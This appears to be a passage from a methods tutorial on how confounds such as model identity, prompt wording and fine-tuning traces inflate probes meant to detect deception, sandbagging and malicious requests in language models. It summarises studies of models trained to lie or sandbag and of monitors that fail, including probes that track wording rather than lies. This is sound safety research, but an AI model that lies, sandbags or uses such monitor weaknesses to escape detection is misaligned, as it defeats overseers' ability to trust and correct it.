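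A model's text can be enough to identify it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), using prompts drawn from the same set. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a response, and it was right on 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% by chance. They then made several altered versions of the text and trained a new classifier on each.

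| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

A researcher who cleaned up the formatting or paraphrased every answer would therefore leave most of the identity signal in place. Much of that signal is in the word choice, since shuffling the words lowered the classifiers' scores by only about eight points. But the classifiers also did well on paraphrases and translations, so the content of the responses must differ too.

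Closely related sources were harder to tell apart. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% by chance. When Sun and colleagues compared two methods of sampling from a single Llama model, accuracy never exceeded 59.6%, compared with 50% by chance. Mixing sampling methods is probably a much smaller risk than mixing models.

### When readable identity is harmless

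A classifier may be able to predict the group from activations even if the probe's score doesn't depend on it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* about networks whose internal features reveal a patient's race. The network's last layer weights those features to predict disease, and those weights can differ from the ones that would predict race.

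Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Deception raises both by 1, while coming from model B raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A probe with weights (1, −1) identifies the model, while one with weights (1, 1) detects deception and is unaffected by the model, because 1 − 1 = 0. If deceptive examples make up the same share of each model's data, the difference-of-means probe has weights (1, 1).

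Now suppose model B tells 90% of the lies and gives 10% of the honest answers. The imbalance adds 0.8 × (1, −1) to the probe, so its weights become (1.8, 0.2). Deception now raises the score by 2.0, and coming from model B raises it by 1.6. The activations are as easy to sort by model as before. The difference between the models now has a large effect on the score only because the labels are no longer balanced across them.

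Zech and colleagues tested this with real images. They drew several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the same hospitals and on images from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUROC, same hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
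| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The hospital was easy to recognise throughout. A network trained to identify it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals, and nearly three quarters of the regions it examined in NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. But when pneumonia rates were equal, the disease network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the difference in rates grew, its score rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had few cases, and the intervals for the first and last rows overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

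So accuracy at predicting the group is a reason to worry only if the table shows that group and label are associated. Even then, it helps to check how much the probe's direction overlaps with the directions that predict the group. Fomin found that 9.2% of the norm of a malicious-prompt probe lay in the 16 directions that best predicted the source dataset, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. This overlap is much more than chance would produce, but those 16 directions may also carry information about malice.

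Equal label rates are not a complete guarantee either, given Kumar and colleagues' result about the examples nearest the boundary.

### Run the probe method on examples with the same label

The most direct check is to run the method on data with no deception in it. The researcher takes honest answers from models A and B, preferably to the same questions, labels one model's answers 0 and the other's 1, and trains and tests a probe exactly as before. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 has to come from group identity, because neither set contains a lie.

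In the worked example, *x* averages 0 for model A's honest answers and 2 for model B's. It separates these two sets with an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, even though neither contains deception. Its AUROC for detecting deception in the pooled data was lower, at 0.81.

Small samples can produce an AUROC above 0.5 by chance. With 100 answers in each set, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.55 would be weak evidence that the sets differ. Splitting one model's honest answers at random gives a useful comparison. If the method reliably separates the two halves, the analysis itself is flawed.

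The team should repeat the test with deceptive answers from both models, if there are enough, because two models may be similar when honest but lie in different styles. Scoring the same-label sets with the team's existing deception probe is also worthwhile, because it shows whether that probe learned identity. Training a new probe shows only whether the method can learn identity from these activations. If model B never gave an honest answer, the team has to collect some, because comparing two other honest models would show that the method can recognise models in general, but not that it can recognise model B.

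The control has to use the same layer, type of probe and method of splitting the data. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows what can go wrong otherwise, using an imaginary brain-imaging experiment. Participants see conditions A and B in each of four runs, with A first in two runs and B first in the other two. The condition has no effect, but the measurement is always 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second. Both conditions therefore average 15, and a t-test, which compares averages, finds no difference.

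Suppose a dataset has four runs, each with one trial of A and one of B. The first trial in a run always measures 10 and the second 20, and A comes first in two of the runs. A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every answer wrong. If A comes first in the test run, it comes first in only one of the three training runs, so A averages 16.7 in training and B averages 13.3. The classifier learns that high values mean A, and it misclassifies both test trials because A is 10 and B is 20. A t-test for confounds would find no problem, although the order of the trials explains the entire result. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore deserves investigation, because a dataset that is balanced overall can become unbalanced when a fold is left out.

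### A lie detector that learned model identity

The clearest case of this failure in AI safety research involves sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes to detect deception using embeddings of deceptive and honest text, which are vectors that each represent a passage. The probes had no access to the internal activations of the models that wrote the text.

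When the evaluation mixed answers from different models, the detector caught 89% of the deceptive answers (95% interval 82% to 94%). When the comparison stayed within one model, it caught 2% (0% to 8%). The probes also distinguished one model's answers from another's with high accuracy when all the answers were honest. Lin and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to recognise the models.

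The drop in recall would be weaker evidence by itself. Recall depends on the threshold for flagging an answer, and a threshold that works for a mixture of models can be wrong for a single one. If all of a model's answers score below the threshold, recall is zero even if the lies score slightly higher than the honest answers. But a bad threshold cannot explain why the method also succeeded on pairs of honest answers. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the method detects model identity. Given the findings of Sun and colleagues, it is unsurprising that embeddings contain enough information to identify the model.

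Sandbagged answers also differed detectably from honest ones. Another method, cross-context consistency, caught 67% of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. It asks the same question in several wordings and measures how much the answers vary. The theory, according to Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, is that real ignorance produces more consistent answers than feigned ignorance.

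Probes on internal activations could do better than these detectors, because a model may represent an intention to deceive that doesn't show in its text. But activations also reveal identity, as the near-perfect separation of Zolfaghari's control fine-tunes showed, so probes on them need the same test.

Correctness was a confound as well as model identity. Lin and colleagues also examined trusted monitoring, in which a model that researchers trust reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it is. Wrong answers tended to get higher suspicion ratings, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Sandbagging produces wrong answers, but so does ignorance, and a monitor that treats every mistake as suspicious can't tell them apart. The label-by-group table should therefore include correctness as well as the model and the prompt. Lin and colleagues recommend that future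 work test detectors on pairs from the same model, control for correctness and report results on honest-against-honest comparisons.

| Check | Warning sign | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label-by-group table | Some groups have only one label, or label rates differ widely | Collect the missing examples, or build matched pairs |
| Group-only baseline | Its AUROC is close to the probe's or higher | Score the probe within groups |
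| Group classifier | It identifies the group accurately, and group and label are associated | Balance the labels or adjust for group, then retrain |
| Same-label test | AUROC is clearly above 0.5, and group and label are associated | Train and test within one model, or add control fine-tunes |

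## Building matched pairs within one model

If the checks show that group identity could explain a probe's score, the most reliable remedy is to collect new data from one model in matched pairs. The two examples in each pair are as alike as possible, except that only one has the property the probe is meant to detect. Because both come from the same model, the probe can't separate the labels using differences between models. This method needs a model that shows both kinds of behaviour. If, for example, the lies come only from a separately trained model, the researcher needs control fine-tunes instead.

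### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Suppose a model answers question *i* once honestly and once deceptively. Write the two activations as

honest: *m* + *c*ᵢ + noise

deceptive: *m* + *c*ᵢ + *a* + *w* + noise

Here *m* is the group mean, *c*ᵢ is the contribution of the question's content and *a* is the effect of deception. The remaining term, *w*, is the combined effect of everything else that changes with the label in every pair. Subtracting the honest activation from the deceptive one gives

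*a* + *w* + noise

The group mean and the content cancel because both answers contain them, and averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise.

In the earlier example, deception lowers *x* by 0.2 and coming from model B raises it by 2. A deceptive answer and an honest answer from model B both include the 2, so their average difference is −0.2, which is correct. Pairing answers to the same question also makes the estimate more precise. If the questions' content shifts *x* with a standard deviation of 3, comparing 200 deceptive answers with 200 honest answers to other questions gives a standard error of 0.32. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.10.

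Pairing does not remove *w*. Suppose every prompt for a deceptive answer contains the word "dishonest", and the word raises *x* by 0.5 whether or not the model lies. The average difference is then −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which has the wrong sign. Adding more pairs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Researchers often use the averaged difference as a direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) computes one from about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, with both prompts in a pair using the same template. When every example has a partner, this average equals the ordinary difference of means, so pairing changes the data but not the formula. Logistic regression doesn't do this subtraction, so to remove the content a pair shares, a researcher has to subtract the pair's mean activation from both members before fitting.

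A deployed monitor can't subtract a partner's score, because it gets each answer without its partner. Suppose deception raises a probe's score by 1, noise has a standard deviation of 1, and differences in content have a standard deviation of 3. A deceptive answer then outscores its honest partner 76% of the time, but outscores an honest answer to a different question only 59% of the time. Accuracy measured after subtraction can therefore be much higher than a monitor's accuracy.

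### Crossing the label with other conditions

Removing *w* requires data in which the nuisance varies independently of the label. Let *y* be 1 for a deceptive answer, as before, and let *z* be 1 if the prompt contains "dishonest". A prompt such as "never give a dishonest answer" puts the word into honest examples, and an incentive to lie can produce deception without it. With all four combinations for each question, the activation is

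*m* + *c*ᵢ + *a*·*y* + *w*·*z* + *k*·*y*·*z* + noise

where *k* is the extra effect of deception when the word is present. Comparing deceptive with honest answers gives *a* without the word and *a* + *k* with it. The average of the two is *a* + *k*/2, and *w* has cancelled. It is worth looking at both comparisons before averaging them. If they point in very different directions, the data contain no single effect of deception, and the average would conceal this.

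*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses this kind of design to study whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. The usual training data contrast test questions in benchmark format with ordinary requests in a casual style.

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | In the usual data | Missing |
| Real use | Missing | In the usual data |

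A probe trained on the two usual cells of this table can reach nearly 100% accuracy by detecting the format. The crossed version fills in the missing cells and trains the probe to separate the top row from the bottom row, so format no longer predicts the label. The experiment also matched the distribution of text lengths in the two usual cells and removed leftovers such as "Answer:" fields from rewritten prompts.

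In *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), each matched set contains all four combinations of two factors in one context. Subtracting the set's mean removes the context without using labels, because every set has the same four combinations. The training and test sentences use different names, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing names.

The model's output can also be a nuisance variable. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a direction computed as the difference between a model's correct and incorrect answers. If the model makes most of its mistakes on one class, such as sentence pairs that contradict each other, the direction largely captures the difference between classes. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each class would remove the problem, as would swapping the class names in half the prompts.

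### Collecting the pairs

To build a matched pair, the researcher chooses what to hold fixed and then changes one thing. The model, question and prompt template are obvious candidates to hold fixed, and *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) also recommends matching topic, length, tone and style. Some changes to the text are unavoidable, so it helps to measure how much a probe's score moves when the text changes but the property does not. *CG-Probes* (2026) did this for probes that grade patients' queries. For two of the graded properties, changing the grade moved the score 3.7 and 6.2 times as much as paraphrasing the query did.

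Several wordings of the same contrast are better than one. Part of *w* is specific to each wording, and part is common to all of them. If the wording-specific parts are unrelated, averaging over five wordings reduces them to about 45% of their size, while using a thousand pairs with one wording leaves that wording's part at full size. Neither method removes the common part, such as a reference to lying that appears in every deceptive prompt.

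Both members of a pair should be in the same set, whether training or test. Otherwise a test example's partner, with nearly the same content and the opposite label, is in the training set, and a probe that has learned some of that content will tend to get the test example wrong. This causes the below-chance scores in Görgen and colleagues' imaginary experiment. Reusing an instruction can instead inflate scores. If the same sentence accompanies deceptive answers in both sets, a probe can score well by detecting the sentence, so some wordings and templates should appear only in the test set.

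A final check on the design is to train a classifier on only the words of the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) did this with word counts from a test set of 400 prompts. The classifier's AUROC was 0.993, compared with about 0.5 for shuffled labels and 0.595 for prompt length alone. A high probe score on such a test set is weak evidence that the probe detects anything beyond wording, though it doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording. If the two prompts in every pair contained the same words in a different order, word counts would give no information about the label.

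### The ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, shows that a probe can badly mislead when its training data leave out half of a crossed design. In the main experiment, language models play a game. A system prompt gives the value of a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which value the model gave. Matched ally and rival trials differ by one word.

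| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally trials, where the model has no reason to lie. The true bit and the prescribed answer are equal on all of these trials, which makes them perfectly aliased. Training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels, so it would produce the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

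Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the model's final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. The probe ranked the truth backwards, so the same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes whose training data also included rival trials recovered the true bit from the same test activations with an AUROC of 1.000, which shows that the truth was still available to a linear probe.

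The labels do not determine which of the two an ally-trained probe will follow, so the only way to find out is to test the probe where the labels disagree. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the bit, and ally-trained probes on those models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Even in models where the probe ranked the truth backwards at the final layer, an ally-trained probe at an earlier layer could reach 1.000.

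An important flaw in the comparison is that the mixed probes had about twice as much training data (700 trials against roughly 350). Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Sample size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because extra ally trials would still contain no disagreement between truth and prescribed answer, and a shortage of data would usually push a score towards 0.5 rather than 0.

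The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may only be detecting a copy of something the model has just read. A variant of the game makes the model work out the bit instead. For example, the prompt might say that two queues hold 74 and 21 items and define the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of 42 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied less reliably than the reward-trained one, and three attempts to use reward training to make a model lie reliably about an inferred bit failed.

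The queue task also shows why a dataset should vary the rule. Half the prompts define the bit by "more than" and half by "fewer than". When Jayabahu trained a probe on prompts with only one rule, the bit always matched which queue was longer. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 at layer 8 on prompts with the same rule. On prompts with the opposite rule it was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, so the probe had learned to compare the queues.

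Training on both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of deception. A team that has never caught the model it monitors lying won't have any, so it still faces the ambiguity.

### Refitted and frozen probes

To compare conditions, a researcher can train a new probe for each one (refitting) or train one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them (freezing). If refitted probes give different scores, the difference may come from a change in the model's activations or in the probes.

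*The Truth Was Never Gone* compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with fixed weights, using 15 instructions to deceive rivals. The frozen probe was fitted on the ally trials of one instruction, and each refitted probe on the ally trials of the instruction under test. Across the other 14 instructions, the refitted probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was widest for an instruction on which the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on rival trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

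The frozen scores show that one direction ranks the truth correctly under all 14 instructions. A researcher who had only the refitted scores might conclude that certain instructions flip the model's representation of truth. Differences in behaviour don't explain the refitted scores. Two of the instructions produced lies on almost the same share of rival trials (80.3% and 80.5%), yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

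Freezing a probe can also mislead, because it tests only whether one direction still works. A direction learned from stated bits fell to 0.282 on the queue task for the reward-trained Gemma model, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Refitting tests whether any linear direction works, so reporting both results lets readers tell whether the signal was lost or moved to another direction.

### What instruction pairs teach a probe

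The most common matched pair in deception research changes only the instruction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced. This version places each of 306 true facts once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after a prompt describing a deceptive one. It cuts off the end of each fact, leaving a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", which the model could complete truthfully or falsely. The probe uses only activations from this fragment, because the system prompt states the label.

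Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that the difference within a pair should represent the model's "intent" to complete the fact deceptively, which is *a* in the notation above. But a language model's activations at each token depend on the tokens before it, so the instruction still affects the activations on the fragment. Leaving out the system prompt's own activations therefore does not remove *w*.

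Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes of this kind, which differed in their prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance, and the set of facts explained only 2.5%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take the small effect of the facts as a further sign that the probes detect intent, because changing the facts changes only the content.

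The explanation may simply be how the pairs are built. Each fact appears in both members of its pair, so its content cancels whether the probe detects intent or wording.

A separate experiment in the same study provides better evidence for the intent reading. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on new scenarios with different wording. In 8 of the 16 types, the probe trained on that type ranked among the top three, where chance would give about 3. It beat the standard honest-or-deceptive probe in 12. These probes clearly detect more than one fixed phrase. However, the new scenarios also included instructions to engage in a particular kind of deception, so a probe that detected the meaning of the instruction would pass the same test. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction,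 which the researchers take as a sign that its direction may not be closely related to strategic deception.

Jayabahu separates the instruction from the lie more directly. If half the examples have each instruction, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree at the rate

½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₐ]

where *d*ₕ is how often the model lies when told to be honest and *d*ₐ is how often it lies when told to deceive. Restricted to rival trials, a Llama model lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. A Gemma model and a Qwen model obeyed every time, which made the labels identical.

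In one test, the researcher inserted replies that stated no value, so the dataset contained no lies. A probe still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when related examples could appear in both the training and test sets. When whole trials and wordings were held out, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 across layers. Part of that drop may come from the smaller training set, which had 1,260 examples instead of 2,100 and three wordings instead of five.

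Another test gave a Gemma model five wordings of the instruction. Four contained contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth did not. At layer 8, probes trained on one of the four had an average AUROC of 0.948 on the others but 0.497 on the fifth, so they were probably detecting the contrasting words. At layer 24, probes trained on four wordings scored at least 0.991 on the one left out. The deeper activations therefore carried something more general than vocabulary, which is evidence for the intent reading.

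But those probes did not consistently detect lying. When instructed to deceive, the model sometimes disobeyed and told the truth. Only two of the held-out wordings produced enough lies and enough truthful answers to compare. For those two wordings, the probes' AUROCs for distinguishing lies from truthful answers were 0.781 and 0.394 at layer 24, and 0.607 and 0.080 at the final layer. The results come from one model playing one game with single-letter answers, but they show that a probe can detect an instruction to deceive almost perfectly without reliably detecting whether the model lied.

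### Role-play, sarcasm and recital

If an instruction-pair probe detects intent to mislead, it should not activate when a model says something false without that intent. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in such situations, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One probe was trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

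The recital test is close to an ideal matched pair. In the original scenario, a student lies to a teacher about late work by claiming that a grandmother had urgent surgery. In the recital version, the model plays an actor in rehearsal and repeats the same line on request, so nobody is deceived.

| Harmless situation | Share flagged as deceptive |
| --- | --- |
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recital | 87% to 100% for both probes |
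| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Under 36% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction-pair probe, 96% for the role-play probe |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play framing, false content or the general topic of deception. No single one of these explains every row. Falsehood, for example, does not explain the low rates on paraphrased and translated lies, which are still false. In the peasant result, the two probes disagreed sharply about the same answers, which shows that they detect different things.

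The high rates are strong evidence against using these probes unmodified to detect intent, but weaker evidence about what the probes' directions represent. The share flagged depends on the threshold, as does the recall of Lin and colleagues' detectors. An AUROC comparing each recited line with the original lie would not have depended on a threshold. The instruction-pair probe was also trained on unfinished facts, whereas the stress tests averaged its scores over complete answers.

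von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used AUROC and a crossed comparison. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some as an ordinary assistant and some in the role of a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt gave away whether the answer was true. They then placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt.

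In another test, the true answer broke the prompt's instructions and the false answer followed them. For example, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer the answers "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
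| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same fact after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false answers after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Each kind of pair removed one confound but left another. The instruction-pair probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer predicted the label. The probe in the second row had learned from pairs that share a prompt, so its performance barely dropped. But in those pairs the false answer contradicts information in the prompt, and the probe failed when obeying the prompt meant answering falsely.

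The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. In a third of its training data, the question comes with an order to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the answer is yes. Both answers appear, labelled by whether they are correct, so the true answer is the disobedient one. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the training data target that confound. Its score of 0.976 under the characters' prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

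These results bear more on truth than on intent. The study counts any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, so a model faithfully playing a flat-earther counts as lying. A probe that detected intent to mislead might correctly leave the character's claims unflagged. Other confounds probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, a probe that uses the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of the study's tests for confounds, including obedience. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

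### Malicious prompts that share a vocabulary

Probes for malicious requests face the same problem, because dangerous requests tend to contain dangerous words. *The Illusion of Intent* removed the most predictive words from test prompts, and the probes' AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models. The drop shows that the probes depended heavily on those words. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means that the edited prompts still differed in some systematic way that the probes ranked backwards.

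Matched pairs offer a cleaner test than deleting words. A question about how to stop a process on a computer and one about how to stop a person's heart might share most of their words, so a probe has to use how the words combine to tell them apart. *The Illusion of Intent* also built pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent, and found further weaknesses in standard probes. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs made probes substantially more robust.

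Other experiments suggest that probes do more than count keywords. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests clearly beat a word-based method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes seem to use some information about meaning but also respond strongly to alarming language.

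The size of the problem varies with the behaviour. In experiments on sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Some of the lost performance may have been legitimate, since a model's written reasoning can be real evidence of what it is doing, but a probe that needs such text adds little to a monitor that reads the text directly.

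## Comparing separately trained models

Often the only deceptive model a researcher has is a model organism, a test model that someone trained to deceive. If it deceives every time, the honest answers have to come from another model, so group and label are perfectly aliased. But the researcher can choose the other model and train several copies of each.

To see why both choices matter, suppose several models read the same text. Their average activations are roughly

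base model: *m*

control fine-tune: *m* + *f* + *r*₀

deceptive fine-tune: *m* + *f* + *r*₁ + *a* + *w*

Here *f* is the effect of fine-tuning on this kind of data, whatever the answers in it. *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the effects of chance in each training run, such as its random starting weights. As before, *a* is the effect of deception, and *w* is the effect of everything else that differs between the deceptive and honest training answers, such as their length. Subtracting the base model leaves *f* + *r*₁ + *a* + *w*. Subtracting the control leaves *a* + *w* + (*r*₁ − *r*₀), and averaging over several runs of each kind shrinks *r*₁ − *r*₀.

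### Why the base model is a poor control

Comparing a fine-tune with its base model takes little extra work, because the base model already exists. But *f* can be large, and it appears even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this with 33 model organisms of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, the words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the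 fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

If the activations of two models differ by about the same shift on every text, that shift is a difference between the group means. Suppose a model learned to lie by training on medical questions. Its activations might shift towards medicine on every text, and a probe trained to distinguish it from the base model could score perfectly by detecting medicine rather than lying. A control model trained on trivia would not solve the problem, because its activations would shift towards trivia.

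The size of these traces depends on how narrow the training data are. Adding one unrelated example for every ten training examples weakened them considerably, and ordinary chat training left few or none. However, a shift can separate two models without translating into recognisable words, so the base model isn't necessarily a safe control when no trace is readable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the shifts directly in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found moderate to high overlap between shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts from other domains.

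Fine-tuning on harmless data can change behaviour too. Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and another copy on scatological material. An AI judge rated 5.88% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.52% of the second's as misaligned. If a model trained on harmful data scored 6%, it would barely differ from these two, even though its score might look worrying beside its base model's.

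### What remained after matching

Zolfaghari avoided the base-model problem by comparing "honest" with "dishonest" fine-tunes. The fine-tunes in each pair had the same architecture, number of examples, learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in training). But the two control fine-tunes were about as easy to tell apart as the honest and dishonest ones, so fine-tuning itself leaves a detectable trace.

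To estimate how much this fingerprint contributed to the honesty probes, Zolfaghari deleted the direction that separated the two controls. The honesty probes' log-loss, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes, rose by between 3.7% and 23.4%, depending on the model. The fingerprint therefore accounted for some of the probes' confidence. Its full contribution could be larger, because another pair of control runs might differ in a direction that this deletion left in place.

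The two conditions also differed in their text. Before any fine-tuning, probes on the original models separated the correct-answer condition from the incorrect-answer condition with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84. The same model produced both sets of activations in each comparison, so the difference must have come from the answers in its input. Running both fine-tunes on identical text would have removed this source of separation.

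Zolfaghari also tested the honesty direction on reworded questions, where its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and concluded that the direction depends heavily on wording. That may be right, but replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If the direction came from the original training runs, the low scores could instead mean that it does not carry over to new ones. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the fine-tunes in this test may have had different training settings.

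Repeating the experiment with new seeds only helps if the researcher combines the runs. Zolfaghari trained one Gemma model with three seeds, and the honest and dishonest versions were almost perfectly separable each time. But any two separately trained models might be that separable, even if they didn't differ in honesty. Training a probe on one seed's pair and testing it on another's would be a better test, because incidental differences between the first two models would not help the probe classify the second pair.

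### How far apart identical recipes end up

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured these accidents directly in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model several times on the same example answers, changing only the seed. For each copy, they recorded which pairs of dictionary features, one at an earlier layer and one at a later layer, were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of links that only one of them has, out of all the links that either has.

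| Models compared | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| Two fine-tunes with different seeds | 0.034 to 0.038 |
| Base model and a fine-tune | 0.057 to 0.061 |

The distance between two models fine-tuned with the same recipe was more than half the distance from either one to the base model. A researcher who compared only one of them with the base model would attribute the whole distance to the training data, although a second run would have changed many of the same links differently.

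The fine-tunes were all farther from the base than from each other, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same result. But four reruns provide limited evidence, however large the gap. If fine-tuning only added run-to-run noise, the base model would be like one more run, and with *k* reruns, each of the *k* + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out. The test therefore can't guarantee a *p*-value below 1/(*k* + 1), which is 0.2 for four reruns. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later made 20 runs, and all 20 were farther from the base than any two were from each other.

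Comparing two recipes needs fewer runs. If the recipes are equivalent, the chance that their runs' distances from the base fall into two separate ranges is at most

2 · *n*₁! · *n*₂! / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)!

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. The same counting argument works for any measurement that gives one number per run, such as a probe's average score.

| Runs of each recipe | Chance of separate ranges if the recipes are equivalent |
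| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/35 |
| 5 | 1/126 |

Separate ranges are no evidence of a difference when each recipe is run once, because they always occur, but with four runs of each they would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues found separate ranges when they compared four of these fine-tunes with four made by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The two recipes also had different learning rates, so the result can't be attributed to the training method alone.

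Hardware can also add a difference. Rebuilding the links on another type of graphics processor shifted the measurement about as much as changing the seed did, and Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier conclusion for this reason. Activations for all the models in a comparison should therefore come from the same type of processor.

The base model is still useful for checking whether a pattern existed before training. In the Qwen base model, 1% of the active later-layer features already received 42.7% of the total link weight. The concentration was about the same after reinforcement learning, so someone who examined only the trained model could have mistaken it for an effect of training.

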